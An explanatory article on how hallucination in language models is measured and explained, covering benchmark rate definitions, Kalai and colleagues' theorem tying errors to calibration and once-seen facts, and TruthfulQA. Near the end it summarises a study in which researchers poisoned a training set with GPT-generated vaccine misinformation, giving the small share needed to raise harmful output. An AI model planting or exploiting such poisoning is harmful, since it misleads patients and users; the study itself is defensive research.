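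A wrong prediction about a fire could be considered a reasoning error. Fan and colleagues exclude reasoning errors from hallucination, so they would probably leave out the questions on which the strongest models do worst. HalluWorld also can't measure inventions like the PGGB answers, because a model can find or work out the answer to nearly every question from what it has been shown, and the correct answer to the rest is "can't determine".

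### One set of answers, three rates

Suppose a model gets 100 questions. It answers 57 correctly and 37 incorrectly, and declines 6. There are at least three ways to turn its 37 errors into a rate:

- 37 ÷ 100 = 37 per cent of all questions
- 37 ÷ (57 + 37) = 39 per cent of the questions it attempted
- 37 ÷ (37 + 6) = 86 per cent of the questions it did not answer correctly

The first rate is the chance that a user who asks one of these questions gets a false answer. The second is the chance that an answer is false when the model gives one. The third is how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly.

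The choice can reverse the ranking of real models. The table compares the worked case with two models from the SimpleQA results of Wei and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked case | 57% | 6% | 37% | 39% | 86% |
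| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 61% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 79% | 21% |

Claude 3 Haiku looks much safer than GPT-4o by the first and third rates but less reliable by the second. It could answer few of the questions correctly and usually declined, but when it did answer, it was wrong about four times in five.

The third rate can rise when a model improves. If the model in the worked case learned the answers to the six questions it had declined, it would have 63 right and 37 wrong. It would make as many false statements as before, but the third rate would rise from 86 to 100 per cent.

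Researchers often want a single score that covers both knowledge and caution. Wei and colleagues report an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share correct overall and the share correct among attempts. In the worked case, these shares are 57 and 60.6 per cent, so the F-score is 58.8 per cent. Adam Kalai pointed out that this score is flawed because it rewards guessing. An extra guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score, so here even a guess with a 30 per cent chance would raise the expected score.

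The alternative is to give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −p for an error. A guess with probability q of being right then raises the average score only if q − p(1 − q) is above zero, or q > p/(1 + p). With p = 1, the model should guess only if its answer is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, and with p = 9, more than 90 per cent. In the worked case, the score per question is 0.20 points with p = 1 and −2.76 with p = 9. Such rules can also shape how developers train their models.

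### The lowest rates in late 2026

News reports about hallucination often quote AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use the third denominator:

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

Here i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct answers and a the number of abstentions. The current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives the same formula. By this measure, the model in the worked case has a hallucination rate of 86 per cent.

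The original test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out the easy ones. Models get no search tool and are prompted to answer only if confident. A Gemini model grades the replies. For a question about the heat content of coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0 million Btu per short ton" is incorrect. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, and abstentions count as zero.

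When the test appeared in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39 per cent. Their hallucination rates were 81 and 64 per cent, respectively. Only three of 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues note that declining every question would have put a model in fourth place.

Accuracy has roughly doubled since then. Claude Fable 5.2 now answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly and has the top score, 67, even though version 1.1 of the test dropped questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon share the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent. When GPT-5.5 led on accuracy with 57 per cent, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate as 17 per cent.

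Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives Carbon's figure to one more decimal place and describes it as the lowest among models that answer at least 45 per cent of the questions correctly. Carbon gave wrong answers to 4.2 per cent of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not 4.2 per cent of all questions or of all its answers. The questions it failed to answer correctly are at most 55 per cent of the total, so it gave a wrong answer to no more than about 2.3 per cent of all questions.

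The same arithmetic gives Claude Fable 5.2, the model with the best overall score, a hallucination rate of roughly 57 per cent, far worse than Carbon's. If 79 per cent of its answers are correct and its score is 67, it is wrong on about 12 per cent of all questions, or 12 of the 21 per cent it didn't get right. The published figures are rounded, so the rate could be off by several points. Someone who mainly wants answers might still prefer Claude Fable 5.2, but someone who could be harmed by a false answer has good reason to prefer Carbon.

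A model that can answer few questions correctly can also get a low hallucination rate by declining nearly all of them, so the rate needs to be read alongside accuracy. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters judging by its name, is third on the current list with 8 per cent. The similarly small MiniCPM5-1B was first in another earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, with 1 per cent.

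There is little sign that models have simply memorised the public questions. Across 86 models, the average score on the public questions was within 0.2 points of the average on the private ones.

### Why HalluHard gives much higher rates

HalluHard has 950 opening questions that require much more than a date or a number to answer, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The tested model is instructed to cite a source for its factual claims. After each of its first two replies, another model asks a follow-up question as the user. For the first three subjects, Fan and colleagues sampled 100 conversations per subject and sent up to five claims from every reply to their judge. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail.

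For programming, the denominator is replies rather than claims. A whole reply counts as hallucinated if it installs or imports a nonexistent package or calls a nonexistent function. The headline figure is the plain average of the rates for the four subjects, so it mixes rates per claim with a rate per reply.

Without web search, the averages ranged from 53.8 per cent for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning to 85.1 per cent for GPT-5-nano. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0 per cent. With search, Opus fell to 30.2 per cent and GPT-5.2 to 38.2 per cent. On programming, however, Opus did slightly worse with search (29.0 per cent) than without it (25.7 per cent).

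A claim fails if its source is wrong or if the source doesn't support it, so a true statement with a bad citation counts as a hallucination. On the research questions, search cut Opus's rate of wrong references from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent and its rate of claims unsupported by the cited source from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent. GPT-5.2's rate of unsupported claims was still 51.6 per cent with search. Fan and colleagues think this is partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model that can't open a paper may have the title and abstract and fill in the rest.

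Mistakes can also carry over from one reply to the next. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the wrong references in a first reply turned up again later in the conversation. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

One test can report a rate of 4 per cent and another more than 50, mainly because the tasks differ. Some of the gap may also reflect progress between models, since HalluHard's published results date from February 2026 and don't include Gemini 4. But GPT-5 alone produces nearly the whole range, although the tests used different settings of the model. Fan and colleagues report that the GPT-5 family gets down to about 1 per cent without search on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics. With search, GPT-5 misses about 5 per cent of SimpleQA. On HalluHard, with extended reasoning and no search, its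 failure rate is 64.8 per cent, and on AA-Omniscience its hallucination rate at launch was 81 per cent. LongFact's questions are about subjects covered many times over on the web. HalluHard's questions are about details that may appear in only one document, which the answer must name. AA-Omniscience's rate is calculated only from the questions the model didn't get right.

The tests also differ in how easy it is to decline. AA-Omniscience instructs the model to abstain when unsure, and short questions make abstaining simple. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained far more often on 350 short questions of the researchers' own than in the long conversations. On those short questions, models were more likely to decline when asked about invented artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. The researchers suspect that obscure items appear in the training text just enough to make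 a model likely to guess. The real PGGB may be one of these items.

### Old findings, tested again

Some well-known results about hallucination come from models that few people still use. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They kept each original set-up, fitted a trend to the results by release date, and called a finding "expired" if the trend had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted, and 3 had become stronger.

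The finding that language models invent references is among those that have expired. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short literature reviews, and 55 per cent of the works it cited did not exist. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented a reference. Turner (2026) describes the rate for the best current models as at or near zero in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study. Some other models still invent references, and a finding can expire on the fitted trend while the effect remains strong in a few models. The findings on invented software packages and on hallucinations in niche subjects have weakened but not expired. This fits the results of HalluHard, where references improved more than the details attached to them.

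To measure hallucinated references already in the scientific literature, Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 hallucinated citations. Those papers predate the newest models that Queen and Zou tested, and many researchers probably used weaker models than the best available. Yin counts citations in finished papers, after authors, moderators and journals had a chance to remove false ones, while Queen and Zou count what a model writes in reply to a fixed prompt. The number of hallucinated citations in papers could stay high for some time even as the rate per prompt falls, if more people write with these tools and don't check the references.

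## Why would a model trained only on true text still state falsehoods?

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues assume that every training text is true and prove that a model that fits this text well will still produce falsehoods about certain kinds of fact, as long as the text is finite and leaves some of those facts out. Hallucination therefore can't be explained only by models copying mistakes from the web.

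Kalai and Vempala (2024) had proved a narrower version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They illustrate the basic idea with a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, and we can suppose all of them are true. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" predicts such text well. But if a program writes new sentences of this kind, nearly all of them will be false, because most combinations of person, food, place and day never happened.

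A proof of this must account for models that make no errors. A model could always output "I don't know", or copy random passages from its error-free training text, but it would predict new text poorly. Another could match the true distribution of text exactly, but Kalai and colleagues note in their 2025 preprint that this would require a prohibitive amount of training data. The proof therefore has to connect a model's errors with how well it fits the text.

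### Turning a writer into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues write V for the valid texts in their finite set of plausible texts and E for the errors. Real text follows a distribution p, which gives no probability to errors. The model has its own distribution, p̂, so its error rate is

err = p̂(E)

They then introduce a second task, Is-It-Valid, which is to decide whether a given text is valid or an error. Half the time the text comes from p, so it is valid, and half the time it is an error picked at random, with every error equally likely. A particular valid text x therefore comes up with probability p(x)/2, and a particular error with probability 1/(2|E|), where |E| is the number of errors.

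Any language model can do this task without more training. We compute the probability p̂(x) that the model gives to the text and label the text "valid" if this is above 1/|E| and "error" otherwise. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of labels that are wrong. The theorem relates the two rates:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term measures how far the model's output departs from real text. If T is the set of all texts that the classifier labels valid, then

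δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

This is the difference between how often the model writes a text in T and how often real text falls in T.

Suppose the only plausible texts are statements that one of 1,000 people has a birthday on one of 365 dates. That makes 365,000 statements, of which 1,000 are valid and 364,000 are errors. Real text mentions everyone equally often, so each true statement has a probability of 1/1,000. The training text happens to cover only 800 of the people.

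A sensible model memorises those 800 birthdays and gives each one its proper probability of 1/1,000. It has learned that a fifth of real text is about the other 200 people, but not which of their dates are right, so it spreads the remaining 0.2 of probability evenly over the 73,000 possible statements about them. Each of these statements gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000.

The classifier labels the 800 memorised statements and all the errors correctly but labels the 200 unseen true statements as errors. Those 200 statements make up 20 per cent of real text and so 10 per cent of the test, which makes err_iiv 0.1. The model and real text both put 0.8 of their probability on T, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 0.2 − 0.003, or 0.197. The actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 0.199.

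### Why the bound holds

The proof considers texts above and below the threshold separately. The classifier labels every text above the threshold valid, so it is wrong only on the errors among them. Each of those errors makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|. The model's error rate on these texts is therefore at least twice the classifier's.

Below the threshold, the classifier labels every text an error, so its only mistakes are on valid texts. Valid texts make up half the test, so twice the misclassification rate here is the share of real text that falls below the threshold. By the definition of δ, the model puts at least that share minus δ of its probability below the threshold. Very little of this probability, at most |V|/|E|, can go to valid texts, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest must go to errors.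 Adding the parts above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

In the birthday example, the model assigns 0.2 of its probability to statements below the threshold. The 200 unseen true statements together account for 0.0005 of that, and false birthdays account for the rest.

The factor of two also makes sense in the extreme case. A classifier that can't distinguish valid texts from errors is wrong half the time, so the bound, about twice that rate, is close to 1. If a model can't distinguish them either, and errors far outnumber valid texts, almost everything it writes will be an error.

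Since E can be any set of errors, the same inequality also explains why models rarely make some kinds of error. A model can learn from the patterns of English spelling that "Greetings" is correct and "Greatings" is not, so it classifies such texts well, and the bound allows it to write them well too. It can't learn which of two dates is a person's birthday in the same way, because a person's name doesn't indicate when they were born.

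Kalai and colleagues also prove a version for assistants, which answer prompts. The fraction |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt. For birthdays in a fixed format this is 2/364, because each prompt has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates.

### Why training makes δ small

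The theorem holds for every model, but a large δ can reduce the bound to zero. The argument therefore depends on δ being small after pretraining.

Kalai and colleagues describe a small δ as a weak form of calibration, which they compare to calibration in weather forecasting. The minimum standard for a forecaster is that the average forecast chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rains. Another standard requires this match on just the days when the forecast is above some threshold. A stricter one requires that it rain on 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast, and likewise for every other number. δ involves only one threshold, 1/|E|. A model that gives all texts the same probability has a δ of 0, even though it has learned nothing about language.

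The pretraining loss gives a model a reason to reach a small δ. Suppose we multiply the probability of every text in T by a number s, and then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the average loss was L, it becomes

L(s) = L − p(T) × ln s + ln(s × p̂(T) + 1 − p̂(T))

At s = 1, the slope of this curve is p̂(T) − p(T), which has absolute value δ. If δ is not 0, raising or lowering s a little would reduce the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. The argument depends on the model being flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment and on training finding it. Both are plausible for a very large network, which gives us reason to expect a small δ but doesn't prove that any particular model has one.

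In the birthday example, making fewer errors raises the loss. Suppose the model puts 0.99 of its probability on the 800 birthdays it has learned and only 0.01 on the other 200 people. Its error rate falls from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. But a fifth of new real statements are about those 200 people, and because the model now gives those statements very little probability, its average loss per statement rises from 8.09 to 8.52. If it gave them no probability, it would never state a false birthday, but its loss would be infinite. Pretraining reduces loss, so it moves the model back towards the version that states false birthdays more often.

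Early evidence from a real model came in 2023, when OpenAI published plots of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and Vempala reprinted. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A, B, C and D closely matched how often those options were right. Afterwards, they matched less closely. This fits the theory, but the plots do not measure δ. Kalai and Vempala note that choosing one of four letters is different from generating text. GPT-4 is also now an old model.

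### How a miscalibrated model can know exactly how sure it is

If a model makes no errors about facts it can't learn, the inequality implies that δ is large, so a model that never hallucinates must be miscalibrated. This seems paradoxical because we would expect such a model to judge its own knowledge especially well.

δ compares what a model writes with what the training text contains, regardless of the confidence the model reports. Consider an assistant that gives the 800 birthdays it knows and replies "I don't know" about the other 200 people. Real text states those people's birthdays a fifth of the time, while the assistant never does, so its δ is 0.2. Yet the assistant could correctly report certainty in the birthdays it gives and a confidence of 1/365 in any date a user proposed for one of the other people.

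In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe an even simpler system, made of a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can answer "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" or "3 + 8", and it outputs "I don't know" for everything else. The system never hallucinates, but it is a very poor model of ordinary text.

A model's stated confidence can also be well calibrated when its answers are bad. A model that is always wrong and always states 0 per cent confidence has no calibration error, while one that is always right and always states 0 per cent confidence has the largest possible error. Kalai and colleagues use these two cases to argue that calibration error does not measure hallucination.

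### Estimating how much the training text leaves out

In the birthday example, we knew that the training text left out people who account for a fifth of mentions. In practice, nobody has a list of the missing facts, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often they will come up, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of things that appear exactly once.

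Suppose a small corpus mentions Einstein's birthday four times, Marie Curie's three times, and three other people's once each, in local obituaries. Three of these ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next mention will be of a new person's birthday is 3/10.

We can see why by removing one mention at a time and checking whether the answer still appears in the other nine. If we remove a mention of Einstein, three others remain, but if we remove an obituary, we lose the only mention of that birthday. This treats each mention in turn as the "next" one, and in three cases out of ten it would have been new.

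Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala earlier used the term "monofact rate" for nearly the same thing. In the singleton rate, "I don't know" replies don't count as answers but do count towards the total number of examples. If the corpus had an eleventh example, in which someone asked for a birthday and the reply was "I don't know", the singleton rate would be 3/11.

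To get from unseen facts to errors, Kalai and colleagues assume that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that each question has one right answer, picked at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. Birthdays come close to this. Kalai and Vempala contrast such facts with systematic ones, such as 572 < 120,523. A model may never have seen that inequality, but it can learn the rule that makes it true. They find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about systematic facts.

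The main step in the proof uses the fact that training can't depend on an answer that was not in the training text. We can therefore imagine that nature picks a missing person's birthday only after training has finished. Suppose the classifier labels k of the 365 dates for this person "valid". The right date is one of the k with a chance of k/365, so the classifier rejects it with a chance of 1 − k/365. The expected share of the wrong dates that it accepts is k/365. Right and wrong answers each make up half the test, so the expected misclassification rate is

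½ × (1 − k/365) + ½ × k/365 = ½

Whatever the model does, it will on average be wrong half the time about unseen facts. Doubling this, as the main theorem does, makes the error rate roughly equal to the share of real text that is about unseen facts. Good and Turing's method estimates that share by the singleton rate. With at least 99 per cent probability, the full result is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

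Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The third term accounts for chance variation in the sample. For the corpus of ten mentions, that term is about 15, so the bound is far below zero and rules nothing out.

Larger numbers give a more useful result. The table assumes a singleton rate of 0.2, 364 wrong dates per person and a δ of 0. Its last column comes from a second part of the theorem, which gives an upper bound on the error rate of one particular calibrated model.

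| Training examples | Allowance for wrong dates | Allowance for sampling | Error rate of any such model is at least | Error rate of the best-case model is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.201 |

If the singleton rate stays at 0.2, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 0.08 with a million examples, but 0.18 with a hundred million. More data makes the estimate more exact by bringing this minimum closer to the singleton rate, but it does not reduce the errors.

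The model behind the last column, which Kalai and colleagues describe in their supplement, memorizes every answer in its training data, including those that appear only once. All its errors are therefore about people whose birthdays never appeared. The theorem uses the facts that appear once only to estimate how many others are missing, and does not predict errors on them. A real network may also forget a birthday that appeared once, which would add errors.

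This model also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. People write "I don't know" when they lack the answer, regardless of what a language model has seen. If 10 per cent of the answers to a certain kind of birthday question in real text are "I don't know", a calibrated language model that has not seen the answer will say "I don't know" about 10 per cent of the time and invent a date the other 90 per cent.

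The training text mentions nearly all country capitals many times, so their singleton rate is about 0 and the lower bound is 0 or less. This doesn't guarantee that a model will get capitals right, but in practice models rarely get them wrong. People publicise books and articles in many places, so these should also have a low singleton rate, and invented references need a different explanation.

Some facts can appear only once even in a collection as large as the web. Kalai and Vempala point to the minutes of public meetings, which record many unremarkable facts that nobody repeats. Developers also remove duplicates from training text. In many collections where a few things are very common and most are rare, the share that appears exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

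### Tests on small models

Kalai and Vempala's 2024 version of the theorem covers text without prompts or "I don't know" replies. They proved that the hallucination rate for such text is at least the monofact rate minus miscalibration, apart from small corrections. For example, if half of all posts about people's lunches contain a fact that appears only once in the training data, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunch posts it writes.

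Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this by varying the monofact rate, the share of records that appear only once in the training data. They took film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They copied each record a random number of times, using distributions in which a few records get many copies, and drew 10,000 training examples from the result. They varied the monofact rate by changing the shape of the distribution.

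Miao and Kearns used these examples to train bigram models, which generate each entry based only on the one before it. Such a model can join the start of one true record to the end of another. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50 per cent. A perfectly calibrated model should have reached nearly 100 per cent. But the theorem's lower bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the monofact rate, so the result is consistent with the bound. The monofact rate alone therefore does not predict the size of the effect. The exact relationship varied a good deal with the model and data, and Miao and Kearns make only qualitative claims about it.

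A second experiment kept the monofact rate fixed and miscalibrated the bigram models by adding extra weight to some of the training examples after training. In some cases, adding weight to 312 of the 5,000 examples halved the hallucination rate. The effect disappeared when all the examples were given extra weight, because their relative probabilities were then the same as before.

The same method gave mixed results on neural networks. Miao and Kearns generated 10,000 artificial biographies with seven attributes each, such as a birth date, a college and an employer, and used them to train four small pretrained models. For T5-small, with a monofact rate of about 28 per cent, they repeated 5 per cent of the examples ten times near the end of training. Hallucination in freely written biographies fell by about 40 per cent. Accuracy on questions about single facts barely changed, while a model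 trained without the repeats kept improving.

For two GPT-2 models, however, repeating examples at the end made hallucination worse, and repeating them at the start reduced it by 8 to 10 per cent. GPT-2 is closer in design to current chatbots than T5 is. Under the theorem, a miscalibrated model can hallucinate less but need not, so these results don't contradict it. They do show that miscalibration doesn't reliably reduce hallucination, because the effect depends on where the model moves its probability. The study is also not a fully independent check, because it acknowledges discussions with Kalai and Vempala and lists two reviewers whose initials and affiliations match theirs.

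### Why miscalibration alone is not enough

Accepting a worse fit to the training text is generally not enough to avoid hallucination, even though the bound subtracts miscalibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use Kalai and Vempala's framework and say that a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements that were not in its training data. When the training data is true, a model has to innovate in order to hallucinate. They prove that a model that innovates nearly always hallucinates too.

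Suppose there are at most K facts and |U| statements the model has not seen. The proof assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If the model gives one of them a nonzero probability, that statement has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. The chance that the model hallucinates at least occasionally is therefore at least 1 − K/|U|. If K is 1,000 and |U| is a million, that is at least 99.9 per cent.

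Das and Srivastava also set a lower limit on how often these hallucinations occur. With the same numbers, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that 98 per cent or more of the probability given to unseen statements goes to false ones. This holds regardless of calibration or training set size. The cautious model in the birthday example was badly calibrated, but almost all of the 0.01 probability it put on people it had no information about still went to false dates.

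The experiment supports the theorem less well than the proof does. The researchers trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and measured how often the output was not in the training data. A person and four language models then judged whether each new text could be a review. The share of output that failed this test closely followed the share that was new. But a text can fail by being nonsense, so the experiment provides little evidence about plausible falsehoods.

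### When an unseen statement is more than a guess

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true rules out learning anything new. A chemist who proposes a compound nobody has made goes beyond the known facts, but not at random. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for a "frontier" of statements that the training data makes more plausible than the rest without settling whether they are true.

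If the frontier statements that a model writes have an average probability γ of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations among them is γ/(1 − γ). The model makes one discovery for every hallucination at γ = 0.5, and one for every nine hallucinations at γ = 0.1. Facts that appear once in the training data suggest that a large part of the subject is still unseen, which leaves room for discoveries as well as hallucinations.

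Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this on two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it. In the first task, the models proposed a formula for a material with given elements, properties and structure. The training examples came from a database as it stood in November 2024, and the test formulas first appeared in its September 2025 version. The researchers varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. When this share went from 0 to 100 per cent, the chance of finding the recorded formula in 16 attempts rose from 21.3 to 27.8 per cent. A second task, in which models proposed edits to DNA sequences, showed the same trend.

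More varied training data could also have produced this result. To check, the researchers built training sets that each had 10,000 examples from 5,000 combinations of elements, and varied only how many combinations appeared once. Discoveries still increased as that number rose. When they instead repeated the training several times, calibration worsened at high monofact rates, and the trend disappeared.

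They also tested gpt-oss-20b on materials from the 2024 database that they had kept out of training. On these, both discoveries and hallucinations increased with the monofact rate, as the theory predicts. On the newer materials, nearly everything the model proposed was already new to it, and a higher monofact rate turned some hallucinations into discoveries. So the link between once-seen facts and hallucination depends on the test questions resembling the training data. The comparison with the original theorem is also loose, since a "monofact" here is a combination of elements, which can include several materials, rather than a single statement.

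### How realistic are the assumptions?

Few facts are completely arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala mention that some people eat the same lunch every day, so a model could guess tomorrow's lunch without having read about it. Facts also overlap. If Alexa Wilkins had lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday, then she has eaten there at some point. Where such patterns help, a model can hallucinate less often than the bound for arbitrary facts. The expansion of PGGB is only partly predictable, because the letters rule out most phrases but still leave a great many.

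The result for rare facts also assumes one wording per fact, which is reasonable for a date in a fixed format but not for ordinary prose. Kalai and colleagues expect more wordings to mean more hallucinations, though they don't prove it. The effect on the bound depends on which responses gain extra wordings. If there were 364 ways to say "I don't know" but only one way to write each date, the valid responses would outnumber the wrong ones, and the bound would be uninformative. Kalai and Vempala avoid the problem by grouping texts according to the fact they state, but their version requires calibration over meanings, which they admit may be impractical to measure.

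The version with prompts assumes that users ask the same questions, in the same proportions, as appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and say one may expect even higher error rates when the assumption is false. That seems right for users who ask about obscure people. But the error rate is an average over questions, so users who mostly ask about Einstein and country capitals would see fewer errors than the singleton rate suggests.

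Assuming a finite set of plausible texts is less of a problem, since any limit on length makes the set finite. Kalai and colleagues also show that the main theorem still holds if the model can also write nonsense. The proof does need many wrong answers for each right one. A yes-or-no question has one wrong answer and, counting "I don't know", two valid ones, so the theorem subtracts 2, which leaves no useful bound. Even one such question in a larger set has this effect, because the formula uses the question with the fewest wrong answers. It is therefore best to apply the bound to one kind of question at a time, such as birthdays. For multiple-choice questions with no option to decline, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound that does not involve δ.

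### What the theorem leaves open about assistants

The theorem applies to any distribution over texts, so it covers a finished assistant as well as a base model. But post-training doesn't aim only to match real text. It can make "I don't know" much more common than it is on the web, which raises δ and lowers the bound, possibly to zero. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues has a passage titled "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models".

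The formula also doesn't give an assistant's error rate. The 20 per cent singleton rate is an illustration, and outsiders usually can't count the facts in a commercial training set. And an assistant with web search can look up a birthday missing from its training text.

The theorem explains why pretraining produces a model that invents some kinds of facts even when its training text contains no errors. The theorem alone can't explain why ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek invented meanings for PGGB, because all three had been through post-training, and the mathematics doesn't rule out answering "I don't know".

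## What do errors, gaps and imbalances in the training text add?

The theorem about rare facts assumes that all the training text is true. Real web text contains false statements, covers some facts thousands of times and others hardly at all, and repeats some pairings of names and phrases so often that a model may use them where they don't belong. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates with such text than in their idealised case. These three faults cause errors in different ways, and removing false statements would fix only the first.

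### Copying a falsehood

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if the model's training text makes it likely. When they asked the largest version of GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

Pretraining can reward such an answer. Suppose seven training passages answer the mirror question with the superstition and three say that the glass shatters. If we treat each answer as a single token, a model that matches these proportions has an average loss of −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3), or 0.61. A model that gives the superstition a probability of only 0.1 has a loss of 1.64, so training favours the first model. Lin and colleagues also used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. With these numbers, it would produce the superstition every time rather than seven times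 in ten.

Other errors occur when a model has learned its training text poorly. Asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered "14812"; the correct answer is 152,643. A model that fits its training text better should make fewer mistakes like this but repeat more falsehoods from the text, so Lin and colleagues expected larger models to do worse on questions about popular misconceptions.

"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" presents 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The first questions were written so that some people would answer them wrongly, then tried on the largest GPT-3. Those it consistently got right were dropped, which left 437. Another 380 were then written without being tried on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was acceptable.

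With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, GPT-3 answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully. A person with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question answered 94 per cent truthfully. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same design. In the GPT-Neo/J family, for example, the largest model was 17 per cent less truthful than a model 60 times smaller.

The scoring may have helped the small models, because a vague answer is rarely false. The smallest GPT-3 answered the mirror question with just "You smash a mirror." But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, in which they didn't have to write anything, so vagueness probably isn't the whole explanation.

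Lin and colleagues also tested whether odd wording had confused the larger models. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores. The GPT-Neo/J models showed the same trend as GPT-3, although nobody had used them to select the questions. These results make a good case that many of the errors were imitative.

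The result about size comes from models released between 2019 and 2021, most of which had only been pretrained. Lin and colleagues later added scores for newer systems, including InstructGPT and a model that could search the web, which did better but still scored well below the human baseline. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues cites several post-training methods that reduce how often models repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so a current model may score high partly because it was trained on them.

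### How little false text is enough

A falsehood can have an effect without being common in the training text. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US government health agency AHRQ, describes an experiment in which Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training set. Researchers call this data poisoning.

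Alber and colleagues trained language models on altered versions of the Pile, a large public collection of text. TechSpot reports that the Pile contained more than 14 million references to the medical topics in the study. The researchers replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of the relevant text on one of three topics with convincing misinformation written by GPT-3.5. Models trained on the altered text produced more misinformation about that topic and more harmful content about other medical subjects.

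The researchers then reduced the amount of false text. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their report that harmful content rose by 4.8 per cent when they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each, and the team had generated 150,000 articles within a day. TechSpot reports that, with the same share of false text, over 7 per cent of the answers contained incorrect information. That figure is a total rather than an increase, so it probably includes mistakes the model would have made anyway.

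Such a small share can matter because an answer about vaccines depends mostly on the text about vaccines. If 0.1 per cent of the 100 billion tokens were about vaccines, that would be 100 million tokens, and the planted articles would make up 1 per cent of them. The planted share could be much higher for a specific claim that few other pages discuss. This effect doesn't explain why the harm also spread to other medical subjects.

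The experiment shows that models are vulnerable to a deliberate attack, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary hallucination. The attackers' articles all erred in the same direction, whereas many accidental errors on the web are scattered and contradict one another.

### Facts with little coverage

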